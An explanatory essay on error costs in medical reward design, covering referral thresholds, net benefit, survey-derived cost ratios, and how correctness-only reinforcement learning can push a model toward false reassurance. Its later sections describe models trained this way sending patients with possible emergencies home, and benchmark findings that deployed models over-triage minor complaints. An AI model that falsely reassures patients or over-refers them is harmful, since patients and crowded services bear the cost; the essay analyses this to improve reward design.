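# Asymmetric clinical error costs and can't-miss diagnoses in reward design

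## Missed diagnoses, over-caution and how models are rewarded

Reward design means choosing how to score each answer an AI model gives during training. In medicine, the scoring has to account for both missing a dangerous illness and sending a well person to hospital unnecessarily, two mistakes that seldom do equal harm.

Suppose a 55-year-old man tells a medical chatbot that his chest has felt tight since he moved some furniture this morning. He has most likely strained a muscle, but he could send the same message if he were having a heart attack or an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's largest artery that can kill within hours. If his aorta is tearing and the chatbot recommends rest and a painkiller, he may die at home. Sending him to an emergency department with a strained muscle would take up a day of his time and some of a doctor's, and he might pay for a scan he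 didn't need.

A can't-miss diagnosis is a condition that may be unlikely but causes death or lasting harm if treated late, such as aortic dissection or sepsis, the body's runaway reaction to an infection. A red flag is a symptom or finding that means a doctor should rule out such a condition. Sudden tearing pain in the chest or back, for example, is a red flag for dissection. A work-up is the set of questions, examinations and tests a doctor uses to reach or rule out a diagnosis. Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is advising more. The most serious form of under-triage is false reassurance, which means telling a patient with a dangerous condition that they don't need urgent care.

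### The harm from missed diagnoses

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that about 795,000 Americans a year die (371,000) or are permanently disabled (424,000) after a clinician misses a dangerous disease or recognises it late. For each of 15 vascular diseases, infections and cancers, they multiplied the yearly number of new cases by the share that clinicians missed in published studies and by the share of misses that end in serious harm. They then scaled the result up to cover all other diseases. The plausible range is 598,000 to just over a million, and a stricter way of counting cases lowered the total to 549,000.

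Miss rates for individual diseases are more useful for training a model than the total. Clinicians miss 1.5% of heart attacks, 35.6% of aortic aneurysms and dissections, and 62.1% of spinal abscesses (pockets of infection beside the spinal cord). Heart attacks are about 13 times as common as the aortic emergencies, but missed aortic cases outnumber missed heart attacks, 34,000 to 19,000 a year, and cause twice as much serious harm. One likely reason is that nearly every emergency patient with chest pain gets an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a blood test for heart damage, and neither reliably finds a torn aorta. The aortic miss rate is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 21% to 52%.

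Emergency physicians have disputed a companion estimate that misdiagnosis in American emergency departments alone seriously harms some 370,000 patients a year. The estimate came from researchers at Johns Hopkins University working with the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. All the major professional societies in the specialty objected, according to ACEP Now's *An incorrect report on emergency department diagnostic errors* (2023). Becker's Hospital Review's *The cost of diagnostic errors in the ER* reports that one of their objections was that many of the underlying studies came from outside the United States. This objection also applies to the national total, because Newman-Toker and colleagues took several of their miss rates, including those for heart attack and aortic disease, from their own review of emergency care. But they also report that measured error rates in emergency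 departments are similar in the US, the UK and Western Europe, which weakens the objection. Preventability is a harder problem, because some patients would have died even with a prompt diagnosis, and the team calls the number of avoidable deaths uncertain.

Research on individual patients is smaller in scale but provides firmer evidence. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 hospital patients, with major harm in five of the 52. Infections and cardiovascular disease were again the most common conditions involved.

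All these figures describe people who were already ill enough to be in hospital or who had a dangerous disease. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that someone who sees a doctor for any reason has less than a 0.1% chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis. Most people who ask for medical advice are in no danger, so the burden of caution falls mainly on them. In arriving at the 795,000 figure, the team deliberately excluded harm from needless tests and from treating conditions that would never have troubled the patient.

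### The harm from over-caution

Harm from over-caution is more scattered than harm from missed diagnoses and harder to add up. Crowding at first appears to be the largest source. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), in *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026), linked long waits in England's emergency departments to 15,860 excess deaths in 2025, up from 1,657 in 2015. RCEM assumed one extra death for every 72 patients who spend eight to twelve hours in the department before admission.

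RCEM blames those deaths on a shortage of free hospital beds, which leaves patients who need admission waiting. When RCEM (2026) surveyed the clinical leads of 81 English departments in January, 92.6% named difficulty discharging patients who were fit to leave as a main cause of crowding, and only 35.8% named large numbers of patients with minor complaints. Unnecessary referrals do lengthen the queue, but this evidence suggests that over-triage is a secondary cause of the crisis.

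There is better evidence on needless testing for chest pain, which accounts for more than 7 million emergency visits a year in the United States. *Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography to Exclude Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Ling, Shaikh and Sibbald, 2025) reports that fewer than one in ten of these patients has an acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attack. Kaiser Permanente's *More testing may not benefit most patients with chest pain* describes a study of 144,577 patients whose blood tests had shown no heart damage. Some emergency doctors refer such patients for stress tests or heart scans far more readily than others, which gave the researchers a natural experiment. Over two years, patients whose doctors referred more had the same risk of death or a life-threatening heart problem as patients whose doctors referred less. At 60 days the referred patients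 had undergone more procedures to open narrowed arteries, but by two years the others had caught up, so testing brought the procedures forward without improving the outcome. *Noninvasive cardiac testing vs clinical evaluation alone* (2018) likewise found that extra testing meant longer stays, more follow-on tests, more radiation and higher bills, with no clinical gain over 28 days.

These results are evidence against further testing in patients whose first tests were normal. The man with the tight chest has not had a blood test or an ECG, and the two studies provide no evidence that he would be safe without them.

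The harm from radiation takes longer to appear. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (2025) projects about 103,000 future cancers from the 93 million CT scans that Americans had in 2023, roughly one for every 900 scans. This estimate comes from a model of radiation dose and covers all scans, including lifesaving ones, so over-caution accounts for only an unknown share of these cancers.

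Scans also turn up incidental findings, abnormalities that nobody was looking for. A harmless nodule can lead to months of repeat imaging or a biopsy. Incidental findings can also help the patient. Ling and colleagues mention heart scans that revealed pneumonia, clots in the lung and aortic dissection. A patient whom a chatbot has sent to hospital three times for heartburn might ignore the fourth warning. This harm is plausible but would be hard to count, because it would show up later as a missed heart attack.

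The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that missed, wrong and excessive diagnoses together account for 17.5% of health spending in a typical member country. The estimate doesn't separate missed diagnoses from excessive ones, so it can't show which cost more.

### Trading one error against the other

Two numbers describe how any test or adviser handles this trade. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the emergency whom it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without the emergency whom it flags anyway. (Medical papers often give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.)

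*Prediction of major adverse cardiovascular events with two risk scales* covers 249 patients who came to an emergency department with chest pain, 26 of whom had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The HEART score adds up points for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and blood test; EDACS is an alternative score. A doctor picks a cut-off and treats everyone at or above it as a possible emergency.

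| Rule for raising the alarm | Events caught, of 26 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 223 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEART, 4 points or more | 26 | 100% | 115 | 51.6% |
| HEART, 7 points or more | 13 | 50% | 10 | 4.5% |
| EDACS, 16 points or more | 21 | 80.8% | 132 | 59.2% |

Raising the HEART cut-off from 4 to 7 removes 105 false alarms but misses 13 patients whom the lower cut-off would have caught. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* describes as a common way to judge a diagnostic test. The curve runs from flagging nobody, which raises no false alarms, to flagging everybody, which misses no one. Moving a cut-off only exchanges one error for the other, so reducing both requires a better test. HEART at 4 points did better on both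 errors than EDACS at the cut-off in the EDACS row, raising fewer false alarms and catching more events.

A rule that misses nobody can still raise mostly false alarms. At a threshold of 4 points, the HEART score flagged 141 patients, but only 26 of them went on to have an event, so about four in five alarms were false. The share of false alarms is high because the emergency is rare, and it rises as the emergency becomes rarer.

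Doctors lean heavily towards caution. *Appropriateness of Cardiovascular Imaging in the Initial Assessment* cites a survey of 1,029 emergency clinicians in which 56.8% would send a patient home only if the risk of a major cardiac event was 0.5% or less. Under the 7-point rule, 13 of the 226 patients below the cut-off had an event, or 5.8%, more than ten times that limit. Under the 4-point rule, none of the 108 patients below the cut-off had an event, though a group that small cannot rule out a true risk of about 2%. The right point on the curve depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral.

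### How reinforcement learning rewards an answer

Unlike a chest-pain score, whose cut-off a hospital can move, a language model has no explicit threshold for advising people to go to hospital. How readily it does so depends in large part on its training, particularly reinforcement learning.

A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, by sampling from a set of probabilities, so it can answer the same case differently on different tries. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by having the model generate several complete answers or dialogues, called rollouts, for each case. A program, or a second model acting as judge, gives each rollout a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the word choices in higher-scoring rollouts more probable and those in lower-scoring ones less probable. After many thousands of cases, the model has shifted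 towards whatever earned reward, whether or not the designers meant to encourage it.

Many medical projects do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several rollouts for the same case, reinforces those that score above the group's average and suppresses those below it. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) used GRPO on 49,275 examples in the last stage of training a model for bone, joint and muscle problems. Unlike the older proximal policy optimization (PPO), GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict the expected reward. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), which sampled four rollouts per question, credits this with making training feasible on a single graphics processor. The seven-billion-parameter model in those experiments still collapsed during GRPO training in every configuration.

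The method needs a score for every rollout, and it is impractical to wait thirty days to learn how each of a million practice answers would have turned out. The easiest substitute is a question with a known answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) describes the simplest version, a correctness reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not, regardless of the reasoning. Medical exams already contained many such questions. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose GRPO stage used only multiple-choice questions. The paper calls right-or-wrong scoring a "deceptively simple reward signal" because a model can often guess the option and earn full reward for faulty reasoning.

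Some rewards do more than mark a multiple-choice answer right or wrong. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* took questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and asked for the answer in words, so a model had to write "ceftriaxone", an antibiotic, instead of the letter B. Its reward combined a judge model's verdict with a count of the medical concepts that the response shared with the reference, minus a penalty for padding and repetition. *MedCEG* (2025) gives the final answer a weight of 0.6, the reasoning 0.3 and the format 0.1. Both rewards still measure closeness to a reference, and a wrong answer in *MedCEG* loses the same 0.6 whether the error would kill the patient or only waste a few hours.

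An exam question also presents a complete case. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes real medical work as acting on indirect and incomplete evidence about a condition that the system never observes. The man with the tight chest has supplied only one sentence. A good doctor might tell him that he has probably strained a muscle but should still get an ECG today. The diagnosis is about what is likely and the ECG advice is about what to do, and an answer key that lists only the diagnosis doesn't cover the advice.

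A rollout earns 0 if it names aortic dissection and sends the patient to hospital when the answer key lists muscle strain. It earns the same score if it names muscle strain and tells the patient to rest when the key lists aortic dissection.

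## How error costs set the threshold for referral

To score those two wrong answers differently, a designer has to decide how much worse one is than the other. That number also determines how likely an emergency must be before a patient should go to hospital.

### The referral threshold

Let p be the probability that the man with the tight chest has an emergency. Referring him is a mistake only if he is well, so the expected cost of referral is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of an unnecessary referral, or false positive. Keeping him at home is a mistake only if he has an emergency, so its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed emergency, or false negative. Referral costs less on average when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

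p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The fraction on the right is the referral threshold. It depends only on the cost ratio, R = C_FN / C_FP, and simplifies to 1 / (1 + R).

Suppose p is 0.08 and an unnecessary referral costs one unit. Referring the man then has an expected cost of 0.92. If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad, keeping him at home costs 0.08 × 10 = 0.80, so he should stay there. If it is 20 times as bad, keeping him at home costs 1.60, so he should go. The two choices break even at a ratio of 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5. Two doctors could agree completely about his chest and still give him opposite advice. (A chatbot can also suggest something in between, such as seeing a GP tomorrow, and each extra level of urgency needs costs of its own.)

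If the two errors have equal costs, the threshold is 50%, and a patient with a 40% chance of a heart attack would be left at home. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) points out that a rule that minimises the number of wrong answers also assumes equal costs. The paper works through an example with unequal costs for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. It measures costs by the percentage of women who would die or suffer severe complications, which is 95 for a missed cancer, 5 for an unneeded operation and 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat. Missing a cancer therefore adds 80 to the cost of treating it, which is 16 times the cost of an unneeded operation. This gives a threshold of 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold ADNEX catches 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of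 the women with benign tumours. At 50% it catches 76% and clears 90%.

The subtraction matters for any can't-miss diagnosis because a missed emergency should count only for the harm that prompt care would have prevented. If treated ovarian cancer had a cost of 90 instead of 15, a miss would add only 5, and the threshold would rise to 50% even though the disease would be deadlier.

The threshold also depends on accurate probabilities. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing all of a prostate cancer model's risk estimates by ten. The model would still rank patients in the same order, so its ROC curve would not change. But a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might turn down a biopsy he needed.

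### When a test beats both choices

Doctors can often find out more before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for this situation. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* lists referral among the decisions that such thresholds can govern.

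A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. When an emergency is very unlikely, even a positive result leaves the probability too low to justify referral, and when it is very likely, even a negative result leaves the probability too high to send the patient home. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the full formulas. Writing Se for the test's sensitivity, Sp for its specificity and R for the cost ratio, they become:

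Testing threshold = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + Se × R)

Test-treatment threshold = Sp / (Sp + (1 − Se) × R)

*The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018) cites figures of about 76% sensitivity and about 88% specificity for an ECG outside hospital in detecting acute coronary syndrome. At a cost ratio of 20, the two thresholds are 0.8% and 15.5%. If the man's 8% risk is a risk of coronary syndrome, it falls between them, so he should have an ECG first. That has an expected cost of 0.49, against 0.92 for immediate referral and 1.60 for staying at home. At a ratio of 10, the thresholds are 1.6% and 26.8%, so the doctors who disagreed about sending him to hospital can agree on doing an ECG first.

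This calculation treats the ECG as free. A test's cost or risk narrows the range from both ends, but the ECG remains the best choice at either ratio as long as it costs less than about two-fifths as much as an unnecessary referral. The calculation also ignores aortic dissection. A model that treated a normal ECG as ruling out every emergency could falsely reassure a man with a torn aorta.

### Net benefit and decision curves

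The threshold applies to one patient at a time. To compare whole policies, Vickers and Elkin introduced a method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) that combines both errors in a single number, the net benefit:

Net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

TP is the number of emergencies the policy catches, FP is the number of false alarms, n is the number of patients, and p_t is the threshold. The last term is the odds at the threshold, which equals 1 / R. At a threshold of 10%, for example, the odds are 1 to 9, so a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues compare this to the calculation of a wine importer who buys in euros, sells in dollars, and needs an exchange rate to calculate profit. Here the exchange rate is the number of false alarms that one caught emergency is worth.

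In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 80 have a dangerous condition. A cautious policy catches 72 of them and raises 230 false alarms, while a sparing policy catches 40 and raises 50. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients, so a value of 49 is as good as catching 49 cases with no false alarms.

| Policy | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Net benefit, R = 1 | Net benefit, R = 10 | Net benefit, R = 100 |
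|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparing | 40 | 50 | −10 | 35 | 39.5 |
| Cautious | 72 | 230 | −158 | 49 | 69.7 |
| Refer everybody | 80 | 920 | −840 | −12 | 70.8 |

The cautious policy is best at a ratio of 10. If the ratio is 1, the sparing policy does much better than the cautious one, but referring nobody is better still. The cautious policy catches 32 more emergencies than the sparing one and raises 180 more false alarms, so it becomes the better of the two once a miss counts for more than 180 / 32, or about 5.6, false alarms. It stays ahead until the ratio reaches about 86, when referring everybody becomes better.

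A decision curve graphs the same comparison, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. Readers can then see which policy does best over the range of thresholds they find reasonable. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out an awkward feature of net benefit, which is that perfect advice scores the share of patients who have an emergency (0.08 here) rather than 1. The advantage is that a caught emergency keeps the same value when the mix of patients changes.

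### Where cost ratios come from

The easiest way to get a ratio is to ask doctors. Harskamp and colleagues surveyed 313 Dutch GPs about acute chest pain. For patients without typical symptoms, about 70% would accept missing between 0.1% and 1.0% of coronary syndromes. Three-quarters would accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each true case, and the most common answer was 10 to 25.

Neither answer is a cost ratio, because both are averages and a threshold concerns the borderline patient. Most people whom a GP sends home are at much lower risk than someone who only just misses a referral, and average and borderline risk can differ widely. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, report that 9% of women with an abnormal result on CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer, have the disease, but a woman exactly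 at the cut-off has a risk of only 1%. Accepting a miss rate of 1% among patients sent home therefore implies a ratio of at most 99, and accepting 25 unnecessary referrals per case implies a ratio of at least 25. A ratio of 50 would fit both, but GPs can't meet both limits with their present tools. Harskamp and colleagues estimate that GPs using judgement alone would get misses below 1% only if they referred virtually everyone, and that a limit of 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals would mean missing between 1% and 5%.

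Emergency doctors want even fewer misses. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) considers a 1% to 2% rate of missed major cardiac events acceptable. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) found that only 31% of 126 emergency clinicians were comfortable with that rate, while half would accept no more than 0.01% or 0.1%. Used as referral thresholds, 2% corresponds to an error-cost ratio of 49, 0.1% to 999 and 0.01% to 9,999. The sample was small and came from one online conference, but the result agrees with the larger survey in which most clinicians wanted a risk of 0.5% or less.

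ACEP's committee chose 2% because it doubted that further testing did more good than harm once the risk had fallen that low, according to ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018). Jerry Jones, an emergency physician, replied that doctors should aim for zero, however unattainable, and asked whether they were working for the patient or the insurance company. Taken literally as a threshold, zero requires an infinite cost ratio and further tests for everyone with chest pain, including patients whom the tests harm.

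The label "major cardiac event" also covers very different outcomes. Samuels and colleagues note that 58% of the events in one validation study of the HEART score were procedures to restore blood flow, not deaths or heart attacks. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, the event rate among patients doctors had discharged drops from 2.2% to 0.5% if only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures count. A ratio of 100 may be reasonable for a missed heart attack and far too high for a delayed elective procedure.

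Surveys may measure doctors' worries as well as patients' interests. Samuels and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain the very low miss rates. For tuberculosis, the bias raises the treatment threshold instead of lowering it. De Rooij and colleagues report that clinicians say they would start treatment only once the probability of disease reaches 20% to 50%, which implies a cost ratio between 1 and 4. Calculations from the harms of the disease and its treatment give a threshold of 2% to 3%, or a ratio of roughly 32 to 49. Doctors seem to feel worse about killing someone with an unnecessary drug than about letting someone die of an untreated disease. In a Rwandan study, adding regret and financial cost to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. A designer who takes a cost ratio from a survey will unknowingly include doctors' regret in the reward, and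 whether it belongs there is debatable.

Health economists try to avoid this by measuring outcomes directly. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life weighted by how healthy it is, so a year in perfect health counts as 1. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) usually accepts treatments that cost up to £20,000 per QALY gained, and sometimes up to £30,000. In *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) used those limits to compare nine rules for deciding whether paramedics should take a patient to a major trauma centre or a local hospital. At £20,000 per QALY, the best rule caught 28.4% of severe injuries and correctly sent 88.6% of the other patients to local hospitals. At £30,000, the best rule caught 87.5% of severe injuries and correctly sent 62.8% of the other patients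 to local hospitals.

This large swing comes from a small average gain of 0.013 QALYs per patient, about five days of healthy life, which the more sensitive rule adds for an extra £339. Other assumptions matter just as much. Abolishing the special payments that trauma centres receive would make the 87.5% rule the best even at £20,000. If moderately injured patients gain three-quarters as much from a trauma centre as severely injured ones do, the best rule at either price sends almost everybody there. QALYs make these assumptions visible, but they don't provide a single ratio for a designer to copy into a reward.

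Trauma systems often set targets for error rates directly. The American College of Surgeons recommends under-triage of at most 5% and over-triage of at most 35%, which *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* interprets as a sensitivity above 95% and a specificity above 65%. In *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested 22 triage tools on English ambulance patients, 3.1% of whom had major trauma. None of the tools met the College's targets. Among these patients, a tool that only just met them would raise 11 or 12 false alarms for each case it caught, so using it would be better than referring nobody only if a miss were at least 11 or 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

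In the same study's decision curve, the best of the 22 tools for anyone willing to accept between 6 and 16 false alarms per true case had a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 37%. That sensitivity would be far too low for a chatbot deciding whether people need a hospital at all, but the patients whom the trauma tool misses still go to a hospital, and Pollard and colleagues assume that about a third of them later transfer to a trauma centre. A missed case does less harm when another doctor is about to see the patient, so a ratio from trauma care doesn't apply to advice at home.

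Triage error percentages can mislead because they depend on the denominator. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* reports that 50 of 93 severely injured patients in Swedish trauma care, or 53.8%, didn't get a full trauma team. Under-triage was still only 4.8%, within the American target, because the usual method divides those 50 by all 1,037 patients who got no full team. Over-triage was 71.3% as a share of the 150 full-team calls, but only 9.8% of the patients without severe injuries got a full team. The service meets only the under-triage target when patients are grouped by whether they got a full team, and only the over-triage target when they are grouped by whether they were severely injured.

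### Who should set the ratio

Wynants and colleagues argue that no threshold suits every setting. They note that a false positive does more harm in a health system with long waiting lists, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it. A crowded emergency department therefore has a reason to use a lower cost ratio. It is unclear whether a rural clinic should use a lower or higher one, because an unnecessary referral might tie up the only ambulance for an afternoon, but a patient wrongly kept at home may be too far away to get help in time. An anxious parent might gladly spend ten wasted nights in hospital to avoid one missed case of sepsis, but the parent's anxiety doesn't make sepsis more likely, and part of the harm from those nights would fall on other patients.

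The patient's condition can matter more than any of this. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study that asked doctors about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for stable hospital patients and 3.4% for unstable ones. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios of about 0.26 and 28 for the same disease. Nicholson and colleagues similarly object to NICE's single 3% threshold for urgent cancer referral, which a consensus of clinicians lowered from 5% in 2015. They would accept a lower threshold for a cheap stool test or chest X-ray than for an endoscopy.

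The standard reply is that any rule for giving advice trades misses against false alarms at some ratio, even if nobody chose it. *'Endless variation on a theme'* finds that trauma triage tools didn't state their intended trade-off, yet older tools favoured sensitivity and newer ones favoured specificity. London's ambulance service changed its tool during the Covid-19 pandemic to avoid overwhelming emergency departments, and kept the new version afterwards.

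The reply is right that the choice is unavoidable, but behaviour usually fits a range of cost ratios rather than one. In *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, GPs in Dutch urgent care referred 157 of about 665 patients with chest pain. Within six weeks, 26 of the patients they referred and six of those they didn't had a major cardiac event. Those decisions were better than referring nobody if the cost ratio is above 5, and better than referring everybody if it is below about 84, so they fit almost any ratio in between. Some behaviour fits no ratio. In the English trauma study, 18 of the 22 tools were not the best choice at any cost ratio.

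The objection also matters less because these ranges are wide. A crowded hospital that put the ratio at 10 and a rural clinic that put it at 80 would both choose the cautious policy in the 1,000-patient example. They would choose different policies only if one of them put the ratio below 5.6 or above 86. Wynants and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model over a range of thresholds. People can set that range by agreeing on the lowest and highest number of false alarms they would accept to find one true case.

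Someone still has to choose the range. Patients have the strongest claim to choose when the consequences of an error fall on them, and ACEP Now suggests that they may accept more risk than their doctors would. A health service also has a claim if the consequences fall on other people in the queue. Harskamp and colleagues conclude that science can't determine the acceptable ratio and want people outside medicine to join the discussion. A company that trains a medical chatbot chooses for all of its users, unless it lets them or their clinics adjust the ratio later. Outsiders may have to infer the company's choice from the chatbot's advice.

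## How rewarding only correct answers can teach false reassurance

A correctness reward sets the cost ratio at 1 because it penalizes every wrong answer equally. This leads to false reassurance in different ways, depending on whether the model must name a diagnosis or decide whether to refer the patient.

### Naming one diagnosis

Suppose that, of all the patients who might send the same message as the man with the tight chest, 70% have a strained muscle, 22% have acid reflux, 5% are having a heart attack and 3% have an aortic dissection. These figures are invented to match his 8% risk of an emergency. The model names one diagnosis and earns a point if it matches the answer key. The expected reward for each answer is therefore the probability that it is right, which is 0.70 for muscle strain, 0.22 for reflux, 0.05 for heart attack and 0.03 for dissection. The model maximizes its expected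 reward by always naming the most likely diagnosis.

A model that instead named each diagnosis as often as it occurs would earn only 0.70² + 0.22² + 0.05² + 0.03² = 0.54. Training therefore pushes the model towards answering "muscle strain" for everyone. Out of 1,000 such patients, it would then diagnose 700 correctly but miss all 80 emergencies.

The grader checks only the diagnosis, so mentioning the 5% chance of a heart attack earns no reward, and it lowers the score slightly if the reward penalises length. Admitting uncertainty earns no reward either. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that a correctness reward can therefore encourage guessing, and adds a reward for well-calibrated confidence.

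GRPO may make the narrowing worse. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that GRPO tends to reinforce correct answers that were already probable and neglect rare ones. The study was on mathematical proofs, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured the narrowing on medical cases. They used GRPO to train copies of the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset that gives several plausible diagnoses for each patient. They rewarded one copy for giving a single correct answer and another for each correct diagnosis in a list of three. The single-answer copy did better when only the top answer counted, at 50% against 42%. But three attempts by that copy contained an average of 0.62 correct diagnoses, while one list from the other copy contained 0.79. Asking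 the single-answer copy for a list raised its average only to 0.67. Over 30 answers to the same case, the single-answer copy gave about four different diagnoses and the list-trained copy about eight.

Single-answer training improved the model's lists of diagnoses, but less than direct training did. It hadn't removed the alternatives, since the original model averaged only 0.31 correct diagnoses when asked for a list. Puri and colleagues also counted all diagnoses equally, so their results don't show whether the missing ones were dangerous.

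Rewarding a model for a list of diagnoses doesn't guarantee that the list includes the dangerous one. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that is higher when the correct diagnosis comes earlier in the list and when the list is shorter. Neither property depends on how dangerous a diagnosis is. Suppose a list already contains muscle strain and reflux, there is a 92% chance that one of them is right, and there is a 5% chance that the patient is having a heart attack. A third entry loses 0.1 points if one of the first two is right and earns 0.5 if the new entry is right. Adding heart attack then loses 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.092 points on average and gains 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the list has a higher expected score without it.

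### Choosing between referral and reassurance

Suppose the model has only two answers, refer or reassure, and the key records whether the patient turned out to have an emergency. Referral earns p points on average and reassurance earns 1 − p, so referral scores higher only when p is above one half, which is the referral threshold for a cost ratio of 1. For the man with the 8% risk, reassurance earns 0.92 and referral 0.08, so the model learns to send him home.

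A model can be wrong about the diagnosis and still right about referral. Another patient might have a 40% chance of muscle strain, a 25% chance of a heart attack, a 20% chance of dissection and a 15% chance of a clot in the lung. The total risk of an emergency is 60%, so even a reward for correctness alone favours referral. But if the model has to name one diagnosis, its expected reward is highest if it answers "muscle strain". A chatbot that based its advice on that answer would tell someone who probably has an emergency to go home and rest.

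The one-half threshold also depends on what the answer key records. If doctors record the advice they would give instead of what later happened to the patient, the key already includes their cost ratio. A panel that wanted an ECG for everyone with an 8% risk would mark "refer" for every patient like the man with the tight chest, and a correctness reward would teach the model to refer them too.

### How average accuracy hides missed emergencies

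When each correct decision earns one point, the average reward is the model's accuracy. The table scores the four policies from the earlier example, in which 80 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition.

| Policy | Correct decisions, of 1,000 | Accuracy | Missed emergencies, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 920 | 92.0% | 80 |
| Sparing | 910 | 91.0% | 40 |
| Cautious | 762 | 76.2% | 8 |
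| Refer everybody | 80 | 8.0% | 0 |

The most accurate policy is to refer nobody, which misses every emergency. If a model drifted from the sparing policy to this one, its developers would see accuracy rise by one percentage point while missed emergencies doubled.

The problem gets worse as emergencies become rarer. In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians labeled 200 real messages from patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. Only 12 described a hazard, a broad category that included heart emergencies, suicide risk and dangerous drug interactions. A model that labeled every message harmless would be 94% accurate. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, caught 45.1% of the hazards in a larger set of 400 cases and correctly cleared 84.4% of the harmless ones. At those rates it would get about 82% of the real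 messages right, so the model that never raised the alarm would earn a higher correctness reward.

Training can push a model toward false reassurance. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a model earned +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one, on data in which some labels were much more common than others. Without balanced training batches, the model overused the most common label and training collapsed on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records. In triage, the most common label would usually be "no emergency".

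Models in general use can also be too cautious. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge urgency, reports over-triage and under-triage separately because overall accuracy obscures them. The models mostly over-triaged patients with minor problems, though they still under-triaged some emergencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest under-triage rate but a fairly high over-triage rate, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage rate but under-triaged more patients. These models have had many kinds of training, so their caution could have several causes, such as the choice of cases in medical training material.

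### How exam questions push the other way

A correctness reward favours whatever is common in the training cases, which may be rare among real patients. Besides the real messages, Basu and colleagues used 200 short cases written by a physician. Of these written cases, 132 (66%) contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the real messages.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The odds of a hazard after seeing some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that evidence is in hazardous cases as in harmless ones. Qwen raised an alarm in 45.1% of hazardous cases and 15.6% of harmless ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 2.9. The ratio for no alarm is 54.9 / 84.4, or 0.65. The table assumes these rates hold in both sets of cases.

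| | Written cases | Real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a hazard | 66% | 6% |
| Odds of a hazard | 1.94 | 0.064 |
| Probability of a hazard after an alarm | 85% | 16% |
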